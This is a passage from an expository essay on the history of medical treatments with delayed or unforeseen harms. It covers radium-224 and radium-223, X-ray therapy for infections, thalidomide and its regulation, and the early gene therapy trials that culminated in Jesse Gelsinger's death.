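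The manufacturer stopped making the drug in 1990 for technical and commercial reasons. In 2000 the German regulator approved the ten-injection course again, although Wick and Gössner had already reported nine leukaemias where fewer than three would have been normal. Use stopped again in 2005, and the regulator eventually revoked the licence, citing the cancer findings and the availability of other treatments.

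Priest, Dauer and Hoel (2020), in *Administration of lower doses of radium-224 to ankylosing spondylitis patients*, argue that this decision relied on too narrow a measure. Earlier analyses had looked only at cancer, but a drug that relieves pain and helps people move might prevent deaths from other causes, such as heart disease. They reexamined the records, comparing deaths from all causes among the men using *hazard ratios*. A hazard ratio here is the death rate in the treated group divided by the rate in the comparison group, so a value below 1 favours the treatment.

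For the 820 men who had received roughly the standard dose, the hazard ratio for death from any cause was 0.88. For all the treated men it was 1.01, meaning no difference from the comparison group, even though their death rate from leukaemia was about three times as high. If these figures reflect the drug's effect, patients lost an effective treatment for pain because it caused a rare cancer, though it did not increase deaths overall, and withdrawing it may have been a mistake.

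The comparison cannot settle this because nobody assigned the patients at random. Some went to hospitals that used radium and others to hospitals that did not, for reasons nobody recorded. The untreated men were also older on entering the study, averaging 43.8 years against 37.5. Priest and colleagues adjusted for age, but they had no information about other drugs and had to assume that the groups were otherwise alike. Men who could attend ten weekly appointments may already have been healthier. If their death rate would have been 10 per cent lower even without treatment, this difference alone would explain most of the apparent benefit. The same bias could hide a real harm in the comparison of all treated men.

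The leukaemia figures come from the same non-randomised groups, but bias is less likely to explain them. It would take a large bias to produce a threefold difference, and mice given low doses of radium-224 are also at risk of myeloid leukaemia, the type that rose most in the patients. A randomised trial could have measured the pain relief within months, but it would have needed decades to measure the effect on deaths.

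### Radium-223 in advanced prostate cancer

Part of the hope for Peteosthor was that a short-lived radioactive substance would collect in diseased bone and destroy the disease there. The approach failed against tuberculosis, but it works to some extent against prostate cancer that has spread to the skeleton.

The main evidence is the ALSYMPCA trial, which Christopher Parker of the Royal Marsden Hospital and colleagues published in *Alpha emitter radium-223 and survival in metastatic prostate cancer* (2013). They enrolled 921 men whose cancer no longer responded to hormone treatment and who had already received the chemotherapy drug docetaxel, could not have it or had declined it. They randomly assigned two men to radium-223 for every one assigned to a placebo, and neither the men nor their doctors knew who received which. All the men also received the best standard care. Half of the placebo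 group had died by 11.3 months. Men on radium-223 typically lived nearly four months longer and reported fewer adverse events, according to the medical news site MDedge. The hazard ratio for death was 0.70. The investigators stopped the trial early because a planned interim analysis had shown the benefit.

The FDA approved radium-223 dichloride on 15 May 2013, but only for men with symptoms from cancer in their bones and no known spread to internal organs (*Radium Ra 223 dichloride injection*, 2013).

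These men receive a substantial dose of radiation. Lassmann and Eberlein calculate that a standard course of radium-223 gives the bone marrow of a 75-kilogram man more than four times the dose from ten injections of radium-224. Their model leaves out the radium that tumours absorb, which would reduce the dose elsewhere. They think radium-223 probably carries similar long-term cancer risks, but that doctors will seldom see them. Most of the men die of prostate cancer first. Median survival after treatment was about 14 months, while radiation-induced leukaemia takes about two years to appear and bone cancer takes eight on average.

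In rough terms:

*late harm ≈ share of patients still alive after the latency × risk among those survivors*

When median survival is shorter than the latency of a radiation-induced cancer, most patients die before the cancer could appear, but not all. If patients died at a constant rate and half were dead after 14 months, about 30 per cent would still be alive at two years and fewer than 1 per cent at eight. Bone cancer would therefore hardly matter, but leukaemia would remain possible in a minority. Lassmann and Eberlein know of only two reported cases. A spondylitis patient in his late thirties, by contrast, can expect to live for decades, much longer than either latency.

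This reasoning applies only to delayed harm. A dying patient has as much reason as anyone to avoid a drug that does harm quickly, and the tuberculosis cases show that serious illness cannot justify a treatment that doesn't work.

### When the patients live longer

Once radium-223 had helped very ill men, doctors tried it earlier in the disease. In the trial that combined it with the hormone-blocking drug abiraterone, the patients had mild symptoms or none, so they were outside the drug's approved use. Men on the combination had more fractures and died on average 2.6 months earlier, according to *EMA PRAC Recommends Restricting Use of Prostate Cancer Medicine Radium 223 Dichloride*, a report from ESMO, the European cancer doctors' society.

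The European Medicines Agency completed its review of radium-223 (*Xofigo*) in July 2018. It ruled out combining the drug with abiraterone and recommended it only for men who had already had two treatments for metastatic disease or could not take the alternatives. *The Case Against the European Medicines Agency's Change to the Label* argued that the evidence did not justify these limits, which might leave the drug available only in the terminal phase of the illness. The critics had a point, because the trial showed that one combination was dangerous in healthier men, which is weak evidence about radium-223 alone in the sicker men whom ALSYMPCA had studied.

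A later trial, PEACE-3, supported using radium-223 earlier, with a different hormone-blocking drug, enzalutamide. *Final overall survival results from EORTC 1333/PEACE-3 trial* (Gillessen, Gallardo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 446 men who received enzalutamide alone or with radium-223. Median survival was 32.6 months with enzalutamide alone and 38.2 months with both. Severe adverse events were more common with the combination, at 69.3 per cent against 57.6 per cent. From March 2018 every participant also had to take a bone-protecting drug. This may explain part of the contrast with the abiraterone trial, but it is hard to be sure because the two trials also used different hormone drugs.

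EORTC, the European cancer research organisation that ran the trial, said in its statement *PEACE-3 trial demonstrates significant overall survival benefit* (2026) that the participants had few or no symptoms. The manufacturer, Bayer, said it would take the combination to the American and European regulators.

Lassmann and Eberlein's argument is weaker for these men. With a median survival of 38.2 months, the same rough calculation gives about 65 per cent of patients alive at two years and about one in six at eight years. A treatment that extends life also gives its late effects more time to appear.

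The benefit of radium-223 probably still outweighs the risk of leukaemia. If that risk rises in proportion to the marrow dose, the drug would cause about three extra cases per hundred patients over 25 years, based on the Wick figures, and few of the men treated will live that long. But this estimate is based on younger people with a different disease, so doctors who give radium-223 early will need long-term records of their own patients.

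### X-rays for infections, from gangrene to ringworm

Before antibiotics, doctors also used X-rays against infections. The strongest case was gas gangrene, a bacterial infection that destroys muscle and killed about half its victims even when surgeons amputated. Van Dijk and colleagues cite a 1941 review in which 42 of 364 patients (11.5 per cent) died after X-rays, surgery and an antibody serum, compared with 35 to 50 per cent after surgery and serum alone. The review collected case reports and was not a randomised trial. Some doctors found X-rays useless, and general care was improving at the same time. But until antibiotics became available in the 1940s, a modest dose of X-rays was a reasonable gamble for a patient with an even chance of dying within days, even if the doctor suspected that it might cause cancer twenty years later.

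Scalp ringworm is a nonfatal fungal infection common in children. It causes scaling and bald patches, spreads easily, and in some forms permanently scars the scalp. Schools often excluded infected children, sometimes for months, and ointments did not reach the hair roots well. X-rays made the hair fall out, which removed much of the fungus. Palevski, Stiebel-Kalish and Bialer (2026), in *Visual outcomes of sight threatening radiation-induced meningiomas after low-dose head irradiation*, describe X-rays as the preferred treatment worldwide until the antifungal drug griseofulvin arrived in 1960. They estimate that more than 200,000 people were treated this way in the 1940s and 1950s.

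Most children had a single session. Operators usually shielded the face and neck with lead, but the brain still received an average of about 1.5 gray (150 rad), according to Braunstein and Nakamura's *Radiotherapy-Induced Malignancies* (2013). The first tumours appeared six years later, and the risk had not begun to fall when follow-up ended after 29 years. Palevski and colleagues put the relative risk of meningioma, a tumour of the membranes around the brain, at nearly ten. Meningiomas are often benign, but they can press on the optic nerves. Of 31 irradiated patients with tumours near the visual pathways, 16 had lost some vision.

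If one person in 1,000 would develop a meningioma without radiation, ten times the risk means ten in 1,000, so 200,000 treatments would cause about 1,800 extra tumours. The infection itself caused a great deal of missed school, discomfort and shame, which is harder to count and which nearly every infected child suffered to some degree. Some parents who knew about both harms might still have chosen X-rays for a stubborn infection, but few would have done so for a mild one.

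A careful doctor in 1950 had reason to suspect that treating a benign condition with radiation could cause cancer, but could not estimate the risk from one low dose to the scalp. The cancers of early X-ray workers were well known, but those workers had been exposed repeatedly. More relevant evidence came in the 1940s, when Cahan and colleagues described patients who had received radiation for benign bone cysts and developed cancers at the same spot five or more years later.

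Doctors should have given more weight to the suspected harm from radiation when treating ringworm than when treating gangrene, because ringworm patients were otherwise healthy children with most of their lives ahead of them. They had reason to try other remedies first and to keep track of the children they irradiated. From 1960, when a drug could cure the infection, even a small risk of cancer was too high to justify radiation.

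The right answer can differ even between patients with the same condition. In the same period, doctors treated children's hearing loss by placing a small sealed radium source in the nose, where it shrank tissue blocking the tube to the middle ear. Van Dijk and colleagues describe a randomised trial of this in more than 1,000 schoolchildren, some of whom received a dummy applicator. Among those with the worst hearing, radium worked clearly better than the dummy. Children with mild loss tended to recover without it, so for them the radiation carried risk without benefit. Later studies found no clear rise in head and neck cancers, although one found slightly more breast cancer and lymphoma.

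In the first half of the twentieth century, doctors treated thousands of infants with X-rays for a disease that did not exist. They misjudged the normal size of the thymus, a chest gland that is naturally large in babies, and believed that an enlarged one could suffocate a child. Adams, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Risk of coronary events 55 Years after Thymic irradiation*, followed up 2,657 people treated in and around Rochester, New York, between 1926 and 1957, nearly all before their first birthday. Their rate of heart attacks was almost the same as that of their untreated siblings. This is reassuring about the heart, but it does not justify the treatment, because the babies had no condition that X-rays could cure.

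## A risk that testing did not cover: thalidomide

*Scope of evidence* means the people, doses and conditions that testing covered. Thalidomide's use went far beyond it. Before Chemie Grünenthal began selling the drug, its researchers had given it to adult animals for up to a month and doctors had tried it on patients as a sedative, but nobody had given it to a pregnant animal. Within a few years, pregnant women in dozens of countries were taking it.

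### The evidence for a harmless sedative

Grünenthal's researchers published their main animal study in 1956. *About the Futile Dream of an Entirely Riskless and Fully Effective Remedy* (Ruthenberg, 2016) describes how they measured sleep. They hung a cage of eight mice from a spring, so that each movement dipped a wire into acid and released hydrogen. They counted the mice as asleep when the amount of hydrogen fell to half its normal level, so a drug could pass the test without putting any of them to sleep.

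They also tested *acute toxicity*, the harm from a single dose, by looking for the dose that would kill half the animals. For phenobarbitone, an older sedative, this was 300 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Thalidomide killed no mice even at doses above 5,000. But *The History of Thalidomide* (Botting, 2002) points out that the researchers never measured how much of the drug reached the animals' blood. Thalidomide barely dissolves in water, so the mice may have absorbed very little. George Somers, chief pharmacologist at the British distributor, Distillers, raised this possibility in 1960. He later found that a finely ground version in sugar solution, which Grünenthal was selling as safe for children, was highly toxic to mice.

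The clinical report published alongside the mouse study covered 300 patients. It had no placebo group and did not state how long the patients had taken the drug.

### Nerve damage, then malformations

Grünenthal launched thalidomide in West Germany in autumn 1957 as Contergan, sold without a prescription. The company sent circulars to about 50,000 doctors and pharmacists and supported its advertising with a study of nursing mothers. Doctors soon found that the drug relieved nausea in pregnancy. By 1960 the drug brought in almost half of the company's revenue.

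From April 1959, doctors and pharmacists told Grünenthal's representatives about patients with cold hands and feet, tingling and dizziness. That October a neurologist named Voss, who had seen three patients with nerve damage after a year on Contergan, asked Grünenthal whether the drug could be responsible. The company replied that "no such side effects have come to our notice". Ruthenberg quotes an internal note from April 1960 in which Heinrich Mückter, one of the drug's developers, acknowledged a growing number of reports and wrote that the company must do everything to avoid a prescription requirement. By the end of May 1961 there were at least 1,300 cases, and Grünenthal was taking steps to restrict the drug to prescription.

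Meanwhile, German doctors were seeing babies with phocomelia, a condition in which the long bones of the arms or legs are short or missing. When a Munich gynaecologist described a case in 1959, he found no similar one in the German literature. By August 1961 Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician, estimated that severe defects of the long bones had become ten times as common in Hamburg. Another paediatrician, H. Weicker, had collected 20 cases, and Contergan came up in five of them. He stopped suspecting the drug because the United States had no such epidemic and he wrongly believed that Americans also used it widely.

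Lenz visited two families on consecutive days in November 1961, and both mentioned Contergan, according to Scientific American's *Medical Sleuthing Identified the Dangers of Thalidomide*. He telephoned Grünenthal on 15 November. A newspaper published his suspicion on 26 November, and the company withdrew the drug in Germany the next day.

In Sydney, the obstetrician William McBride had made the connection months earlier. Three babies with similar limb malformations were born at his hospital between 4 May and 8 June 1961. The hospital had 4,000 births a year, and he had never seen such a case there. Thalidomide was the only drug that all three mothers had taken. The hospital stopped using it in June. McBride also told Distillers' Australian staff, but the London office did not receive his report until 21 November. In a letter to *The Lancet* that December, he reported multiple severe abnormalities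 in almost 20 per cent of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide during pregnancy, whereas about 1.5 per cent of all babies have some congenital abnormality.

### How many children, and why some escaped

Thalidomide is usually estimated to have affected 10,000 or more children, including about 5,000 in West Germany, according to *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*. The true number is unknown. Between 30 and 40 per cent of affected infants died, and nobody counted the miscarriages. Some of the malformations also have other causes, so doctors needed to know whether the mother had taken the drug. According to The National Archives' *Thalidomide and society*, British medical officers often could not find out because records were missing and neither mothers nor doctors could remember the prescriptions.

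Thalidomide harms the embryo if taken between about day 20 and day 36 after fertilisation, when many women do not yet know they are pregnant. The type of injury depends on the day. Kim and Scialli (2011), in *Thalidomide*, list days 20 to 24 for the outer ears, 24 to 32 for the arms and 27 to 34 for the legs. *Molecular Mechanisms of the Teratogenic Effects of Thalidomide* reports that a single 50-milligram tablet could be enough to cause injury. But a woman who took the drug every night starting in the fourth month would probably have had an unharmed child.

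This pattern confused even specialists. Josef Warkany, perhaps the leading expert on birth defects, still doubted in April 1962 that thalidomide was to blame. Some mothers who had taken it had healthy babies, and some mothers of affected babies said they had never taken it. Researchers later established that the mothers with healthy babies had often taken it too late to do harm, and that some of the others had unknowingly taken it in mixed remedies whose labels did not name it. The strongest evidence against the drug was that the epidemic ended after its withdrawal.

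Acute toxicity tests could not have revealed the danger, because thalidomide harms embryos at doses that only make the mother drowsy. Tests on pregnant animals could have, depending on the species. After the drug was withdrawn, Somers gave it to pregnant rabbits, and within five months he had published a description of offspring with shortened front legs. Mice are less sensitive than rabbits. Kim and Scialli describe a common strain of laboratory rat as resistant, but Botting cites a 1962 experiment that produced malformations in the same strain. Part of the explanation may be that affected rat embryos usually die and the mother's body reabsorbs them. The harm would then show up as smaller litters, which a researcher looking only for missing limbs would overlook.

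### Whether anyone could have known

Ruthenberg, who is otherwise scathing about Grünenthal, partly accepts its defence that it met the testing standards of the time. He argues that no regulator or manufacturer was asking for tests for malformations, that nobody would have known which animal to use, and that the effect on embryos was an unpredictable accident. Warkany, the leading specialist, still doubted the connection after the withdrawal, so it is hard to blame a company chemist for failing to predict it in 1956.

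Botting replies with the example of meprobamate, a rival sedative that its developer described in 1954. The developer fed it to rats for 15 months, mated them in the twelfth week and examined the newborns. He also gave it to dogs and monkeys and traced what happened to it in the body. Some companies did study offspring at the time, but one example doesn't show that this was standard practice. The same test might also have missed thalidomide if the rats had absorbed too little or if nobody had thought to count the litters.

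Grünenthal could not have predicted that thalidomide would cause children to be born without arms. But it knew that nobody had tested the drug in pregnancy, and its leaflets still recommended it to pregnant women, which would have been unjustified even if the drug had turned out to be safe. By the spring of 1960, the company also knew of enough nerve damage in adults to doubt that Contergan, its brand of thalidomide, was harmless. Nerve damage in adults does not imply damage to embryos, but the main reason for assuming that the drug was safe in pregnancy was the belief that it was harmless.

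No German court ruled on the question. Seven Grünenthal executives went on trial in May 1968, but the case was settled in December 1970 without a verdict, according to dpa Picture-Alliance's *Thalidomide*. AFP (2012) reported on a later Australian lawsuit that accused the company of hiding the extent of the problems from its distributors and US officials. Grünenthal denied wrongdoing.

### What Frances Kelsey asked for

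West Germany had no effective drug law when Contergan went on sale. In the United States, a company had to send the Food and Drug Administration evidence that a new drug was safe, but the drug won approval automatically if the agency raised no objection within 60 days.

The American firm Merrell applied to the FDA in September 1960 for approval to sell thalidomide. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the agency the month before. In an FDA oral history, she recalled that her supervisors thought a sleeping pill would be an easy start. She found that most of the thirty or so doctors' reports were more like testimonials than studies. A colleague who reviewed the animal work questioned how well the body absorbed the drug, and another, who read German, found translation errors in the chemistry. The reviewers told Merrell that the application was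 incomplete, and told it the same when it resubmitted.

Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from Leslie Florence, a Scottish doctor who had seen nerve damage in four patients on thalidomide. She asked Merrell to question its investigators about similar cases. In May she wrote that the company seemed to have known about the problem and not disclosed it frankly.

The nerve damage also led Kelsey to ask about pregnancy. Doctors had recently learned that hormones given to prevent miscarriage could masculinise baby girls, and that newborns could not break down some drugs as adults do. Thalidomide could injure an adult's nerves within months, and a fetus might be exposed for up to nine months. Kelsey asked for case histories of women who had taken it throughout pregnancy. Merrell had only a study of late pregnancy, was unwilling to do another, and offered a warning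 label instead. In a memo of 26 September 1961, she was still raising the possible effect on a fetus, while Merrell pressed to have the drug on sale by Christmas. KevinMD's *How one woman prevented a pharmaceutical disaster* (2019) reproduces the memo.

Kelsey had not predicted birth defects. She said that she and her colleagues "were not thinking in terms of absent arms or legs", and that the news from Germany surprised her. Luck also played a part, since better data on nerve damage and a warning label might have got the drug approved before Lenz made his call. But she had reason enough to wait without knowing what the injury would be, because Merrell wanted to sell a drug that pregnant women would take and could not show that it was safe for them.

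### Twenty thousand American patients

Merrell did not need approval to hand out thalidomide for testing. It gave about 2.5 million tablets to 1,267 doctors, who gave them to some 20,000 patients, according to figures from a *Sunday Times* book quoted in HuffPost's *When Mad Men Met a Sedative*. The company told many of these doctors that approval was close and that they need not bother much with records. Many patients did not know that the drug was experimental.

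On 30 November 1961, Merrell told Kelsey that the drug had been withdrawn in Germany, but it kept its application open until March 1962. In December it sent its first warning letters, but only to some investigators, such as the thirty or forty named in the application. The FDA did not learn how many doctors had the drug until April 1962, when it demanded a full list.

The agency questioned the doctors, checked birth statistics and found about 17 affected children, roughly half of them exposed to thalidomide from abroad. That count is probably too low, as Kelsey acknowledged. Ruthenberg reports that one doctor in Cincinnati, Ray Nulsen, delivered more than a dozen malformed or stillborn babies. Merrell's medical director had written a reassuring article about thalidomide in late pregnancy, which Nulsen published as his own. When Weicker wrote to American centres to ask about cases, only Cincinnati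 reported any. He discounted them because he thought the whole country was using the drug.

After years of argument over drug law, a newspaper story about Kelsey broke the deadlock in Congress, which unanimously passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments in 1962. Under the new law and the regulations that followed, a company had to give the FDA its safety evidence before testing a drug on people, name its investigators and report alarming side effects immediately. Investigators had to obtain patients' consent. Companies also had to prove that a drug worked, a requirement that critics later blamed for delaying useful medicines. In 1966 the FDA set out standard animal tests for fertility, malformations and harm around birth.

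### Leprosy, myeloma and cereblon

In 1964 Jacob Sheskin, who ran a hospital in Jerusalem, gave leftover thalidomide to a desperately ill leprosy patient to help him sleep. The man's pain and other symptoms almost disappeared. He had *erythema nodosum leprosum*, an inflammatory reaction that causes painful lumps under the skin and sometimes severe nerve inflammation. The FDA's *Supervisory Review of NDA 20-785* describes a later trial that randomly assigned 92 patients to thalidomide or aspirin and treated many of them again, for 214 courses in all. According to The New York Review of Books, the agency's reviewer, Janet Woodcock, concluded in 1998 that thalidomide improved symptoms quickly in most patients. The FDA approved it that year with what she called "extraordinary restrictions".

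In a 1994 experiment, thalidomide stopped new blood vessels from growing in rabbits' eyes. Tumours need a blood supply, so cancer researchers became interested in the drug. In 1999 Seema Singhal, Bart Barlogie and colleagues reported on 84 patients with multiple myeloma that had resisted earlier treatment. In about a third of them, the abnormal protein that the cancer produces fell by at least a quarter. Vincent Rajkumar led a randomised trial in 207 newly diagnosed patients. Adding thalidomide to the steroid dexamethasone raised the response rate from 41 to 63 per cent, but it also raised the rate of blood clots in deep veins from 3 to 17 per cent. The FDA approved the combination in 2006.

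Nobody knew how thalidomide harmed embryos until much later. By 2003 researchers had proposed more than 30 explanations. In 2010 a Japanese team showed that the drug binds to cereblon, a protein that helps cells mark other proteins for destruction. Kim and Scialli describe the main evidence, which came from zebrafish. When the Japanese team blocked production of cereblon, the embryos developed fin and ear defects much like those that thalidomide causes. When the team gave embryos an altered cereblon that thalidomide binds only weakly, the drug did little harm.

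Other researchers later found that thalidomide changes which proteins cereblon marks for destruction. In myeloma cells these include two that the cancer needs to survive, and in embryos they include one that limbs need to grow. The drug's benefit and harm therefore both start with its effect on cereblon. Mouse cereblon differs slightly from the human version, which helps explain why mice are less sensitive to the drug.

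Chemists have since developed more potent relatives of thalidomide, including lenalidomide and pomalidomide, which also treat myeloma. Kim and Scialli cite a rabbit study in which lenalidomide harmed embryos only at doses that also poisoned the mother. But it caused limb malformations in monkeys, and American doctors prescribe it under pregnancy controls similar to thalidomide's.

### How restricted distribution works

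The 1998 restrictions formed a programme called the System for Thalidomide Education and Prescribing Safety (S.T.E.P.S.). Doctors had to register with it, then explain the drug's benefits and dangers to each patient and obtain signed consent. Women who could become pregnant had to take regular pregnancy tests and use two forms of birth control. Men also had to follow contraceptive rules, because the drug passes into semen. Registered pharmacies supplied no more than four weeks' tablets at a time, with no automatic refills, and turned away prescriptions from doctors who had skipped a step. Patients also had to take part in follow-up surveys.

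Preventing birth defects in women taking thalidomide depends mainly on contraception. A pregnancy test becomes reliable about two weeks after fertilisation, and the damage can start on day 20. If a woman takes a test every 28 days and conceives at a random point between tests, the first test able to detect the pregnancy will fall between day 14 and day 42. The chance that it comes before day 20 is 6 in 28, or about one in five. A missed period would alert some women sooner. Testing is better at stopping women who are already pregnant from starting the drug.

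Kim and Scialli judged in 2011 that the programme had so far succeeded in the United States. The Slone Epidemiology Center's *Evaluation of the Thalidomide Fetal Exposure Prevention Program (Thalidomide Survey)* describes the patient surveys used to monitor it from 1998. But conditions were favourable because relatively few patients could become pregnant. Most American thalidomide goes to people with myeloma, which is mainly a disease of older adults.

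### Continuing births in Brazil

Brazil has more leprosy than any country except India, and the disease affects many younger people. Doctors in Brazil have prescribed thalidomide for complications of leprosy since 1965. A Latin American monitoring network recorded 34 births affected by the drug in South America between 1969 and 1995, 33 of them in Brazil.

Brazil's present rules, which date from 2011, resemble the American ones. *The organization, weaknesses, and challenges of the control of thalidomide in Brazil* describes a single public manufacturer, registered prescribers, signed forms, pregnancy tests and a limit of 30 days' supply. In practice, the health ministry had not built the national patient register the rules require, and some health centres dispensed thalidomide without valid accreditation. A 2015 survey found a responsible pharmacist in only 43 per cent of the primary care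 centres it evaluated.

Even a complete register would miss some exposures. In 2005 a woman in Rondônia who did not know she was pregnant took her husband's tablets. The next year a 17-year-old had twins with malformations after taking thalidomide that a doctor had prescribed to her mother for myeloma. In Maranhão, a woman's treatment was stopped, as the controls are meant to ensure, because she was not using contraception. She still had tablets at home, took several before she knew she was pregnant, and gave birth to an affected daughter in 2010.

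Between 2015 and 2018, after the stricter rules took effect, the authorities learned of five more pregnancies exposed to thalidomide. Brazil buys millions of tablets a year, and researchers have found more births with this pattern of malformations where more of the drug is distributed. The World Health Organization does not recommend thalidomide for leprosy complications because many patients live where medical supervision is poor. Steroids are an alternative, so doctors in such places can reasonably avoid thalidomide even though it works.

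## Trials that ran ahead of the science: gene therapy

Gene therapy began under the stricter American drug-testing rules that followed thalidomide, and most trials also went before a public federal committee, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee. Researchers still enrolled thousands of people before anyone had a reliable way to deliver a gene.

### How a virus delivers a gene

A virus reproduces by getting its genes into a cell. To make a *vector*, researchers remove some of the genes the virus needs to multiply and add a human gene. Doctors can inject the vector into the patient. *Progresses towards safe and efficient gene therapy vectors* explains that they can also take cells out of the patient, treat them with it in a laboratory and return them.

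The immune system recognises a virus largely by its protein shell, which a disabled virus still has. A large dose can therefore cause a severe reaction within hours, even if the virus cannot multiply.

Retroviruses pose a slower danger. They splice their genes into a cell's chromosomes, so the cell's descendants inherit the new gene and the benefit can last for life. But researchers in the 1990s could not control where the gene landed. If it landed beside a gene that makes cells divide, the virus's on-switch could turn on that gene too, and the patient could develop cancer years later.

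### From Cline to the first approved trials

Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy in 1980, before good viral vectors existed. That July he treated two patients with beta-thalassaemia, an inherited shortage of haemoglobin, one in Israel and one in Italy. He removed some of their bone marrow, mixed it with DNA that included a healthy globin gene, and put it back. His university's review committee had not approved the experiment, and it rejected his application the same month because it wanted more animal studies. The treatment did not help the patients, and as far as anyone could tell, it did not harm them. Cline resigned as head of his division, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, withdrew some of his funding.

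In 1990 French Anderson and Michael Blaese of the NIH began the first approved gene therapy trial for a genetic disease. Their first patient was a four-year-old girl whose immune system failed because she lacked an enzyme called ADA. They used a retrovirus to add the missing gene to her blood cells. She did well, but she kept taking the usual medicine, so it was hard to tell how much the gene contributed.

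Trials multiplied anyway, and by June 1995 the advisory committee had approved 106 protocols and 597 people had received transferred genes. The NIH was spending about $200 million a year on the field, and companies were thought to be spending more. The NIH's director, Harold Varmus, asked a panel to review the work. *Report and Recommendations of the Panel to Assess the NIH Investment* (Orkin and Motulsky, 1995) found that nobody had yet clearly shown a benefit to patients or permanently corrected a genetic disease this way, even in a mouse. Vectors reached too few cells, and many studies lacked suitable controls, so researchers learned little even from failures.

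The panel also worried that overselling gene therapy might lead people with cystic fibrosis to neglect their lungs while waiting for a cure they believed was close. It warned that companies were using the "premature initiation of clinical studies" to attract investors. Some industry researchers objected to the report's tone, Brown wrote in *Industry Researchers Decry Tone Of NIH Gene Therapy Panel Report*.

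But the panel wanted human studies to continue, because researchers could not answer every question by studying animals. It cited the cystic fibrosis trials, in which researchers had discovered that they had underestimated the body's response to adenoviruses. In the same month, December 1995, the advisory committee approved a trial that would put an adenovirus into the livers of adults with a mild disease.

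### The trial in Philadelphia

Ornithine transcarbamylase (OTC) deficiency prevents the liver from clearing ammonia, a waste product of protein. Without a liver transplant, only about half of those born with it live to age five, according to Steinbrook's *The Gelsinger Case*. People with a partial deficiency can often control it with drugs and a low-protein diet.

James Wilson, who directed the Institute for Human Gene Therapy at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn), wanted to supply the missing gene. He worked with the surgeon Steven Raper and Mark Batshaw, a paediatrician who had helped develop the standard drug treatment. In *Lessons learned from the gene therapy trial for ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency*, Wilson (2009) recalls that an early version of their vector almost completely corrected the disease in mice for several weeks to a month.

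The human trial was a phase 1 study, and the researchers did not expect participants to benefit. The consent form also warned that participants would probably become immune to the virus and so be unable to receive it as a treatment in future.

The team first planned to enrol dying newborns. After consulting ethicists, doctors and patients' families, it chose adults instead, partly because parents in such a crisis could hardly give free consent. In newborns, the vector's side effects would also be hard to tell apart from the disease. Adults could decide for themselves but had much more to lose. Some members of the advisory committee objected, and one thought the treatment would be more acceptable in children whose lives were in danger. The committee approved the protocol by 12 votes to 1, with 4 abstentions. Members also disliked infusing the virus straight into the liver's blood supply, so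 the researchers agreed to use a vein instead. The FDA later asked them to go back to infusing the liver directly, and nobody told the committee about the change.

The trial plan called for six groups of three or four people, with the dose roughly tripling from each group to the next, from 2 billion virus particles per kilogram of body weight to 600 billion. The highest dose was one-seventeenth of the dose at which an earlier version of the vector had killed monkeys. Because the newer version was milder in mice, Wilson's team believed the true safety margin was 100-fold to 1,000-fold.

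Groups this small can miss a serious danger. If a dose kills one person in three, everyone in a group of three will survive it about 30 per cent of the time (two-thirds cubed). The only person to receive the top dose before Gelsinger was a 19-year-old woman, who had a fever and flu-like symptoms but survived. She would have had a 50 per cent chance of surviving even if that dose killed half of all recipients.

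There were warnings at lower doses, where participants had fevers, low platelet counts and signs of liver damage. According to Steinbrook, some liver reactions were severe enough that the protocol required the researchers to halt the trial, but they continued and did not tell the FDA immediately. Meanwhile, Wilson's laboratory was giving adenoviruses to more monkeys for a separate cancer project. At the highest dose, older versions of the vector killed animals, while monkeys that received the trial's version survived with low platelets and small bleeds under the skin. The team discussed these results, decided they added nothing new, and left them for its next annual report to the FDA.

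The consent form mentioned possible liver failure but not the monkeys that had died. Jesse Gelsinger's father, Paul, wrote in *Seeking justice for my son* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2009) that neither he nor Jesse had heard about those deaths. Paul's conversations with Batshaw had also led him to believe that the treatment was working. He learned otherwise at a public meeting three months after his son died and later sued.

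One sentence in the form disclosed that Wilson, Penn and a company called Genovo had a financial interest in the outcome, but not how large it was. Wilson had helped found Genovo, which held the rights to market his discoveries and by 1999 was giving his institute more than $4 million a year. He and his family owned 30 per cent of the company in non-voting shares. When another company agreed to buy Genovo in 2000, he was due stock worth about $13.5 million, though the stock's price later collapsed. Wilson says Genovo gave the trial no direct support, but Steinbrook lists it among the main funders of the research. Wilson at first denied having a conflict of interest, but later accepted that nobody, including him, could rule out its influence.

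Gelsinger was an 18-year-old from Tucson, Arizona. His disease was fairly mild because some of his cells had a normal OTC gene, although it had put him in a coma in December 1998. He told his father that the worst that could happen was that he would die and help doctors save sick babies. Near the time of treatment, his blood ammonia was fluctuating around the limit for taking part. The protocol did not specify when it had to be below that limit, and his doctors went ahead.

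They infused the virus on 13 September 1999. About 18 hours later he was jaundiced and confused, which had not happened to any earlier participant. His immune system was reacting violently to the virus, and his organs failed one after another. He died on 17 September.

### Bad luck or premature use

Penn maintained that nobody could have foreseen Gelsinger's death. That may be true of the scale of his reaction, which researchers still cannot explain. In an interview for Scientific American's *Gene therapy* (2009), Wilson suggested that antibodies from an earlier infection had made the reaction worse, but he cannot test this because no blood samples from before the treatment remain.

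The decision to treat Gelsinger was still unjustified, whether or not anyone could have predicted his death, because under the protocol's own rules the trial should already have stopped. The vector was also a poor candidate for treatment, since its effect in mice lasted a month at most and immunity would probably prevent a second dose. The best argument for it is that a month of working enzyme might carry a newborn through the first crisis. But *Adenoviral Vectors for Gene Therapy of Hereditary Diseases* reports that the virus reached only about 1 per cent of liver cells in the trial.

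Wilson later said that the whole field had expanded too early. He told Scientific American that scientists were "drawn into the simplicity of the concept" and did not see that they knew too little to begin human testing. He added that he wouldn't have proceeded "with what I know now". He was speaking in hindsight, but Orkin and Motulsky had described the same ignorance in 1995, before the first participant received the vector.

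In 2005 Penn and Batshaw's hospital each paid the government a little over $500,000 to settle claims that researchers had made false statements about the trial and had not obtained proper consent. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Settles Case of Gene Therapy Study That Ended With Teen's Death* (2005), neither institution nor the three researchers admitted wrongdoing. Wilson agreed not to sponsor a clinical trial for five years. In his 2009 article he conceded that a number of the government's allegations "had merit".

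### Children without an immune system

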